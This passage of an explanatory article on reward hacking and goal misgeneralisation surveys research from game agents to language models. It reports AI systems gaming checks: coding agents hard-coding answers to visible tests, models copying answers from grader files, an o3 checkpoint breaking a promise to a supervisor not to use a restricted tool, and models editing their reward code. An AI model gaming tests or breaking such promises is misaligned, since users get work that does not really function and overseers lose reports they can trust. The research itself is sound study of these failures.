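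The anecdotes do establish that the problem can happen and, in the simplest cases, why. The bicycle, the boats and the StarCraft agents used different learning algorithms in different worlds, but all of them repeated something that earned reward each time. The arithmetic of the shuttling vehicle explains this without any assumption about what the agents understood. It also explains why the faults look so obvious afterwards. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias and ask for some leniency towards experimenters who didn't foresee the problem.

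The same kind of search also produces surprises that people welcome. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that was so unconventional that some players thought its operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and human players have since learned from the program's style. Libratus, a program that beat leading poker players in 2017, sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars when the pot held only a hundred or so. Professionals had associated such bets with bad players, but Libratus used them successfully, and they have since become much more common at high stakes. Once Sims had closed the loopholes, his creatures also found many interesting ways to move that obeyed the laws of physics.

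In Go and poker, the score is very close to what the designers want, which is to win, so a strange move that raises the score is a discovery. In CoastRunners, an equally strange way to raise the score was a failure, but the agent could not tell the difference. Krakovna and colleagues place both kinds of result on one spectrum and say there is no objective way to distinguish between them. Someone who knows the mission has to judge the behaviour.

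## Why can stronger optimisation of a reasonable objective give a worse result?

The examples of circling boats and falling creatures don't show whether a better agent would have made the same mistakes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) by training agents of different strengths on the same flawed rewards. In five of their nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became stronger.

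### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues used four simulators: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river. For each simulator they wrote down a true reward, and then one or more proxies with a deliberate fault. The faults were of three kinds:

- Wrong weights: the proxy counts the right things in the wrong proportions, for instance by penalising lane changes too little.
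- Wrong concept: the proxy measures something else in place of what matters, such as average speed in place of travel time.
- Wrong scope: the proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion into the side streets.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No |
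| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short travel times | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores the political cost of restrictions | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No |
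| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Concept | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk, not the cost of treatment | Concept | Yes |

Wrong weights caused harm in one of four cases and wrong concepts in three of four, though nine cases are too few to establish a pattern.

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also checked other ways of making an agent stronger. When they let the cars in the traffic simulator control their acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. Testing more of the population gave the COVID-19 agent better information, but the true reward fell slightly. Longer training made the result worse in one of the Riverraid cases.

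### The car that never merges

In the best-known case, cars from a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The agent controls a few of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The designers want short travel times, but the proxy rewards a high average speed.

Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The average speed went up because the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down for merging cars.

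A small example shows how the two measures can diverge. Ten cars have to cover one kilometre, and the average speed includes cars that are standing still.

| What happens | Average speed | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| All ten cars drive at 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 50 s |
| Nine drive at 25 m/s, and the tenth waits and takes 600 s | 22.5 m/s | 96 s |
| Nine drive at 25 m/s, and the tenth waits and takes an hour | 22.5 m/s | 396 s |

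If all cars drive at the same speed, a higher average speed always means a shorter travel time. But if one of ten cars driving at 20 m/s stops, the average speed falls by only 2 m/s, however long the car stands still, while its travel time grows without limit. Stopping it raises the average speed if the other nine can then each drive more than about 2.2 m/s faster. With fifty cars, a gain of about 0.4 m/s each would be enough.

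Making the tenth car wait briefly could be a good idea. The nine faster cars save 10 seconds each, so the average travel time improves as long as the tenth car loses less than 90 seconds. But average speed doesn't show whether the tenth car waits briefly or stays on the ramp for ever.

*Correlated Proxies* repeats the merging experiment and reports the true reward, which is based on travel time, so scores closer to zero are better. A policy that imitates human driving scored $-2{,}280$, an agent trained on average speed scored $-57{,}380$, and an agent trained directly on the true reward scored $-930$. So strong optimisation is not harmful in itself, since with the right reward it did much better than imitating human driving.

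In four of the five bad cases, the true reward fell suddenly when the network reached a certain size and the agent switched to a different behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Tests on agents below that size would give little warning of the fall, which is a problem for anyone who wants to test small agents first and extrapolate to larger ones.

### The four harmless proxies

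In four cases larger networks did no harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game's score, which players normally raise by destroying enemies. The larger networks steered better and survived much longer, which increased both rewards because the game also gives points for passing checkpoints.

Two of the harmless cases still showed problems. Some of the Riverraid agents that avoided shooting found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where it can survive without shooting at anything. With the other Riverraid proxy, which gives smooth movement too little weight, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

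One of the harmful cases is also open to dispute. For the insulin simulator, Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient with little money, so the true reward was the cost of treatment and the proxy was the risk to health. Larger networks kept the patient safer but used more insulin. At the assumed prices of \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin, extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for every 4,200 units or so. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same simulator but makes health the true reward and has the proxy prioritise the cost of insulin. Judged by health, the larger networks' treatment would probably count as an improvement.

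Pan and colleagues also wrote the faulty proxies themselves, so "five out of nine" is not an estimate of how often real rewards go wrong.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. People now call this Goodhart's law, and usually say more simply that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Goodhart's original remark in discussing how to give machines the right goals.

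Goodhart's law covers several problems. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four, which examples from travel can illustrate.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the proxy is an imprecise measure of the goal. Suppose a taxi company times one trip on each of a hundred equally good routes and chooses the route with the fastest time. That trip probably met fewer red lights than usual, so later trips on the route will usually be slower. The choice does no harm, because the other routes are no better.

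In the extremal form, optimisation leads outside the range in which the proxy was a good guide. For example, a high average speed is a sign of free-flowing traffic among human drivers, but they hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently, as the merging car did.

In the causal form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. Drivers brake less on clear roads and also arrive sooner, but rewarding a car for not braking doesn't clear the road.

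In the adversarial form, someone manipulates the proxy on purpose. For example, a taxi driver who earns a bonus for average speed might switch off the recorder in traffic jams. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models trained against an imperfect grader. It describes this form as unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak for such strategies, and warns that its results might not hold for models strong enough to use them.

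Pursuing a proxy too far can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and prove that which form applies depends on how often the proxy is very badly wrong. If huge errors are practically impossible, a very high score still reflects some real merit. If they are rare but not extremely rare, the highest-scoring options tend to be those with the largest errors, so a stronger search is better at finding errors.

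### A hiker with the wrong compass

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward can rise at first and then fall. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Writing these visit counts as $F^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

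The visit counts work like coordinates on a map, so each policy is a point. The formula is linear, so each reward function corresponds to a fixed direction, and a policy's return depends only on how far it lies in that direction. The environment limits what an agent can do, so the possible policies form a shape with flat sides and corners.

Imagine a hiker in a fenced field who should go as far north as possible, but whose instructions are to go as far north-east as possible. Distance north is the true reward, and distance north-east is the proxy. At first, every 100 metres of walking north-east takes the hiker 71 metres further north. Then the hiker reaches a fence that runs east-south-east. Following it for 100 metres still gains 38 metres towards the north-east, but takes the hiker 38 metres south. A hiker who stops at the fence therefore ends up further north than one who keeps following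 the instructions to the corner.

To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, such as grids and random networks of states. For each, they drew a true reward at random, made a series of proxies that resembled it less and less, and varied how hard the agent optimised them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Designers do not choose rewards at random, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often the fall happens in real projects, but it shows that the fall is common but not inevitable.

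### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, and they prove that nearly all pairs of rewards are hackable. If the true reward is progress north across a field and the proxy is progress north-east, some steps increase the proxy but lead south. Even if the proxy follows a compass that is only one degree off north, about one in 180 of the steps that increase it still lead south. The only proxies without such steps are those that point exactly north, and so rank all policies as the true reward does, and those that point in no direction, and so give every policy the same return.

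The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the agent can make small changes to the probabilities of its actions in any direction. Considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not avoid the problem, because some of them can still be changed slightly in any direction and remain nearly optimal on the proxy.

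If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there may be no two policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. The proxy is then unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies that behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to it. Their cleaning robot, whose proxy left out the kitchen, was safe because it could only clean a room or not clean it. Suppose it can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else. Its expected reward is then 0.5 on both measures. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so switching from that to the coin toss raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

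A hackable proxy can still lead to the right behaviour. Suppose a vehicle has three routes to the same place, and its designers want it to arrive quickly but reward it for average speed.

| Policy | Average time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 12 min | 30 km/h |
| Main street | 9 min | 32 km/h |
| Highway | 6 min | 60 km/h |
| Highway on 40% of trips, ring road on 60% | 9.6 min | 42 km/h |

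The proxy ranks the three routes correctly. But it also ranks the mixture in the last row above the main street, although the mixture takes longer, so the proxy and the true objective are a hackable pair. An agent that fully optimises average speed will nevertheless take the highway every time, as the designers want. At most, the wrong ranking affects an agent that is still learning.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a tiny disagreement the same as a disastrous one. It also counts cases where some excellent behaviour scores badly on the proxy, which are mostly harmless because training is unlikely to produce that behaviour anyway. Their example is an agent that learns to wash dishes and misses a chance to solve climate change, which is no cause for concern. Experiments are needed to find out how often hacking occurs and how bad it is.

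### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a stronger result from stronger assumptions. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the proxy includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The figures below show one possible course of events, starting from a system with plenty of diversity and well-being.

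| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but the true utility rises and then falls below its starting value. At the start, giving up a little diversity adds seven times as much revenue, which is a worthwhile trade. Halfway, the exchange is one for one. By the time diversity is down to 1, giving up a little more adds only a seventh as much revenue. The system keeps trading because losing diversity doesn't lower the proxy.

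If optimisation settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under certain conditions, the true utility eventually falls below any chosen level. The person must dislike extreme trade-offs, so that increasing one attribute at the expense of another eventually stops being worthwhile. At least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and optimisation must continue to the end.

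These conditions explain why some omissions are harmless. In the example, diversity cannot fall below zero, so the loss is limited, and a system that stopped halfway would have been a clear success. A missing attribute that doesn't compete with the others for resources may not get worse either. When Distelzweig and colleagues cut the weight on lane alignment, their cars still stayed aligned. The result is more worrying for attributes such as pedestrian safety, which a vehicle can trade for speed and which can become very bad.

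### A proxy that fits ordinary behaviour

An agent can hack a proxy that correlates well with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found a clear positive correlation in most of the cases where hacking occurred. The correlation was usually lower for a fully trained agent than for one at the start of training, but still high. The exception was average speed at the merge, where the correlation was negative.

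*Correlated Proxies*, however, found a positive correlation between average speed and the true reward at the same merge, because it measured the correlation under human-like driving. The correlation depends on how the cars are driven as well as on the two rewards, so the paper's definition of reward hacking requires a positive correlation $r$ under a chosen reference policy.

With this definition, the paper proves a lower limit on how much a trained policy $\pi$ improves on the reference policy:

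$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each $\Delta J$ is the gain over the reference policy in average reward per step, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. The term $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how much the two policies differ in what they do and how often. It is zero if they behave identically and very large if the trained policy often does things that the reference policy rarely does.

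For example, suppose that $r = 0.8$ and that human drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on ramps. If the trained policy spends 2% of its time there and otherwise drives as people do, the square root is about 0.06. The true reward is then certain to improve if the proxy has gained more than 0.06 standard deviations. If the trained policy spends half its time on ramps, the proxy has to gain about 3 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement. (This suggests keeping an agent close to the reference policy as a remedy.)

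The theorem applies only if the trained policy does only things that the reference policy sometimes does. The vehicle in the park fails this condition because it takes the footpath, which no human driver does. Among human drivers its reward matches the true reward exactly, so $r = 1$ and the square root is zero, but the theorem gives no guarantee about a vehicle that takes the footpath.

The researchers tested the definition in five environments, including the merge. In each, the agent trained on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy. This is good evidence that the definition fits known cases, but not that hacking is frequent, because the researchers tuned the training settings partly to make hacking occur.

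### Do more capable agents exploit more?

Pan and colleagues' agents were small by today's standards. Several studies from 2026 test the same question on language models, and their results differ depending on what "stronger" means.

More training with a weak grader can make the results worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical questions. A weak grading model rewarded answers by checking them against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models checked the same answers without influencing the training. Of the criteria that the weak grader newly counted as met, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The model's score on a separate medical test peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With a better grader,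 the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the test score was still rising when training ended.

Model size made hardly any difference in this experiment. Models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all started near 39% and ended about 25 points higher. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* similarly found that training on the visible reward in small grid puzzles widened the gap between the visible and hidden rewards in models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), however, found that hacking in its test environment appeared only in models large enough to have also learned what the grader would accept.

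In programming, stronger models do better. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests that check features one at a time and hidden tests that check whether the features work together, as the instructions require. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller. Part of this gap may be lack of skill, since a weak model can fail the hidden tests without having looked for a shortcut. Some shortcuts were unmistakable, though. For example, one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

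The gap persisted when Zhao and colleagues let agents keep revising their programs against the visible tests, and in the worst tenth of runs it often grew. It also grew with the size of the task. For every tenfold increase in program length, the gap exceeded by only the worst tenth of runs widened by about 27 percentage points.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on office-like computer tasks that offer shortcuts, such as copying the answer from a file meant for the grader. Depending on the model, the share of runs with shortcuts ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training was reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9%. Their later training also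 differed in other details, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

Models that almost never took shortcuts on Thaman's standard tasks took them more often on harder versions. This and the programming results suggest that shortcut use depends on how hard the task is for the model. A model that can do the work properly has less to gain from a shortcut, so on a fixed set of tasks a more capable model may well take fewer of them. But people give more capable models harder tasks, and on those a shortcut may again be the easiest way to a high score.

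## Does the trained agent pursue the reward it was trained on?

A language model that copies an answer from the grader's file gets a high score, but it was not necessarily pursuing the score. It may simply have learned on earlier tasks that such files contain answers.

"The agent maximises its reward" can mean that training selects policies that score well, which is how the algorithms work. It can also mean that the trained agent has the score as its goal and would look for new ways to raise it if circumstances changed. An agent can score very well in training without having that goal.

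### What the reward does during training

Suppose the designers of the vehicle that takes the footpath switch off learning, then change the reward to count a drive through the park as a 100-minute delay. The vehicle keeps taking the footpath because it chooses by its stored estimates, which no longer change. With learning switched on, one more trip would lower the footpath's estimate from −5.6 to about −56, and the vehicle would return to the roads.

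Policy-gradient methods use the reward only to change the policy. Suppose one network drives to the station to get the reward, and another follows tram tracks, which always lead there. Both get the same return, so nothing in training favours either.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares training an agent with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. People mostly pursue things that used to go along with having descendants, such as food and love, rather than as many children as possible.

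It is hard to see how reward could be the goal of many game-playing agents. For example, an agent that learns a boat-racing game from the screen sees the boats and targets but not the rule that calculates reward from them.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only reward. The game generates its levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

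The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that in a new situation the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can bring about much worse outcomes.

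While the coin was at the end of every level, going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. Going right was apparently easier to learn.

Experiments in mazes gave similar results. A simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and when the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In another maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When it was then given a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It had learned the colour rather than the shape, and nothing in its training had indicated which mattered.

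A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. The agent trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

These agents used an actor-critic method, in which the actor chooses the moves and the critic predicts returns. In CoinRun, the critic predicted high returns near the end of a level whether or not a coin was there, so it had learned a stand-in for the reward. The actor had learned a different one. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases.

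Langosco and colleagues give an exact definition of goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of a run, one in which the agent pursues some goal and one in which it reacts to its surroundings by a fixed rule. The agent has misgeneralised if it earns little reward but the goal explains its behaviour better than the rule does. They tested this definition on a small grid with runs they generated themselves. Runs that headed for the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for runs that followed a memorised route and otherwise wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

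### Changing the levels instead of the reward

Suppose a vehicle receives a reward of 1 for reaching the station, and the station is at the end of the high street in every training town. In a new town where the station is elsewhere, the vehicle might still drive to the end of the high street and stop. Its passengers would be as badly served as those in the park, but the designers would have a different fault to fix.

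| | Vehicle in the park | Vehicle on the high street |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward | −1 per minute | 1 for reaching the station |
| Is the reward what the designers want? | No | Yes |
| Score when the vehicle fails them | The highest of any route | 0 |
| What the designers should change | The reward | The training towns |

A larger reward for reaching the station would not help, because in the training towns it would equally raise the reward for reaching the end of the high street. The designers have to add towns where the station is somewhere else. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. The mouse needed more variety, and kept relying on location until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large region.

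Training in more varied towns would not keep the other vehicle out of the park, because a reward of −1 per minute favours the footpath wherever it is quickest. Designers can often tell which fault they have from the score on the written reward, which is high with reward hacking and low with goal misgeneralisation.

But someone has to notice that the station is always at the end of the street in the training towns. A real environment contains many such coincidences, and designers would like to know which ones will affect what an agent pursues. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 training sequences, each with one or more tasks, and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It found that salient features drive what the agents pursue, which fits the preference for the yellow gem.

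### Learning what the grader wants

Reward is a more plausible goal for a language model than for a game-playing agent. Before reinforcement learning starts, the model has learned from text what tests, graders and rewards are. If it sometimes reasons about what the grader will check, and this raises its score, training strengthens the habit.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research asked a checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, a copy saved partway through training, for a random odd number. A stray block of data next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

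Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The definition includes models that seek reward only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to themselves. It doesn't require a model to care about the reward number stored in a computer's memory.

Some researchers expect reward-seeking to become more common, because working out what the grader rewards helps an agent score well in nearly every training environment. Varying the training environments, the usual remedy for a wrong goal, may not correct reward-seeking. Moving the coin exposes an agent that has only learned to run to the right, but an agent that correctly guesses what earns reward in each environment scores well however the designers arrange the training.

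The cheating observed in language models in 2025 is weaker evidence for reward-seeking than it may seem. Most of it consisted of unintended solutions, such as a program that contains the expected answers to its tests, and a model can learn such tricks as habits. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. This model resembles the agent that runs to the end of the level. Conversely, a reward-seeking model can behave impeccably as long as it believes that good behaviour earns reward.

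Attempts to change the reward itself have been much rarer. In 2024 Anthropic trained versions of its Claude model in settings where they could practise milder kinds of gaming, then gave them a chance to edit the code that computed their reward. The models edited it in well under 1% of trials. This is evidence against a drive to raise their reward by any means, but it is little evidence either way about a drive to satisfy the grader.

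Models often write out their reasoning, but this doesn't establish whether they pursue the reward they were trained on. A model that writes "To get a high score, I should do this" may be stating its aim or just using a convenient way of thinking about the task. A model can also act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

If a model is reward-seeking, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. To test this, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treated a false claim as fact. They didn't put the claim in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve it there or recognise it as a test.

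Most of the claims concerned trivial points of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a list comprehension. One copy of a model learned that its grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

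$R$ is the share of answers that contain the feature $f$, here comprehensions. $G_f$ means that the grader prefers the feature, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other party, such as the users, prefers its opposite. The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader's preference, −100 for one that always follows the users' preference, and 0 for one that uses the same style whatever either prefers.

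The researchers included the opposing party because of a problem in earlier trials. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want comprehensions too. If documents mention only the grader, a model may likewise infer that users share the grader's preferences, and change its style to please them.

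To check the measure, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model favoured the party it had been trained to please. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. In one, the grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The gap changed much less in the other model, which matched Redwood's impression that it had picked up only a weak tendency to hack.

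Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to o3 checkpoints from a run that trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

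In a further experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
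|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Compared with believing that the grader rewards honesty, believing that it rewards finishing the task about doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise about as often before training on any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It behaved from the start as if it already assumed that finishing the task was what counted, and it became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

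This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model reward-seeking, but it comes from one training run, mostly on programming tasks, and from checkpoints without the safety training a released model gets. The researchers matched the documents for length and variety, but they can't rule out that some other difference made the grader's preferences more persuasive.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

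Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found related evidence inside its model Claude Fable 5, which represents environments differently depending on how easily a model could exploit them. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model was using that representation to earn reward at least some of the time.

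### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, presents a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Most arguments about these pressures have so far been qualitative, and measurements would let researchers compare and test them.

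One argument of this kind is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, works through it in a toy model. On each task, the language model either reasons about the reward or relies on skills specific to that task. The dynamics resemble an equation that biologists use for competing variants in a population, which in its simplest form is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(1-p)\,(s_R - s_L)$$

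Here $p$ is the probability that the model reasons about the reward, $s_R$ is its average score when it does, and $s_L$ is its average score when it relies on local skills. Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as $s_R$ is larger than $s_L$. Both scores improve with practice, and practice on one task can carry over to others.

For example, suppose a model gets 10,000 practice runs at booking journeys, and each transport company's website has quirks that take 100 runs to learn. With ten companies, the model gets 1,000 runs on each website and can learn all their quirks, but with 1,000 companies it gets only ten runs on each, too few to learn any. In either case, the model can use up to 10,000 runs to practise working out what the grader checks.

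In the toy model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training environments are varied enough. The rarer it is, the more environments this takes. But the result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as local skills do. It also assumes that local skills don't help a model that is reasoning about the reward, an assumption the post calls probably unrealistic. The post proposes testing these assumptions on small language models before applying them to large training runs.

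A more basic limit to the argument is that varied training favours any strategy that works everywhere, including working out what the user wants. Reward-seeking earns more only where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, so a more accurate grader would reduce its advantage. Even a perfect grader would not remove reward-seeking, because both strategies would earn the same reward.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training would favour about equally, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. It mentions inoculation prompting, in which developers change the instructions during training so that exploiting a flawed grader no longer violates them. A model that tries to follow its instructions can then score nearly as well as one that seeks reward.

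Designers may therefore face a conflict, because varied training corrects an agent that runs to the end of the level but might encourage a model to learn how its grader works.

### Telling the explanations apart

A model may behave well or badly in training out of habit, to satisfy its grader, or to do what its users want. These causes would lead to different behaviour when circumstances change.

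| Change | Habit | Reward-seeking | Doing what users want |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model comes to believe that the grader rewards something else | No effect | Behaviour follows the new belief | No effect |
| The model learns that the grader now penalises a familiar shortcut | It still takes the shortcut | It stops | It was not taking the shortcut |
| The model is convinced that nobody will grade its work | No effect | Hard to predict | No effect |
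| The model can safely edit its own score | It has no reason to | It does so if it wants the number itself | It leaves the score alone |

The experiments with invented documents use the change described in the top row. The late o3 checkpoints behaved much as a reward-seeking model would, though the degree varied by task. The situation in which nobody grades the work matters most for safety, but it is the hardest to create, because researchers have to record what the model does and a capable model may suspect that it is being recorded.

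Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model might rely on learned habits about what pleases users in ordinary conversation, but reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task.

The distinction affects how developers should respond to a model that cheats. If the cheating is a habit, they have to train it away, and telling the model that the grader has changed will make no difference. If the model is reward-seeking, convincing it that the grader now penalises cheating may stop the cheating at once, but only on work that it predicts will be graded.

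## Do agents built on language models show the same gap?

An agent built on a language model is a model connected to tools, so it can read files, run programs and take many steps on its own. People give it its mission in words, whereas the vehicle in the park received only a reward of −1 per minute. The model has also learned from a great deal of human writing what people usually mean by a request, including much that they leave unsaid.

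Developers often train coding agents with an automatic check, such as a program that runs a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass. The agent observes the instructions, but its reward comes from the check. If following the instructions is also the best way to pass, training strengthens that behaviour. Otherwise, training favours whatever passes, even if the instructions clearly forbid it.

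### A test with a typing error

Suppose a railway company asks an agent for a function that takes a departure time and an arrival time and returns the length of the trip in minutes. The instructions forbid treating the test cases specially. The third of the three tests has a typing error and lists a trip from 08:00 to 09:30 as 80 minutes instead of 90.

| What the agent submits | 09:00 to 09:40, expects 40 | 23:50 to 00:10, expects 20 | 08:00 to 09:30, expects 80 | Score |
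|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct function | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0 |
| A correct function with an exception for 08:00 to 09:30 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| A list of the three expected answers | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| A note that the third test is wrong | – | – | – | 0 |

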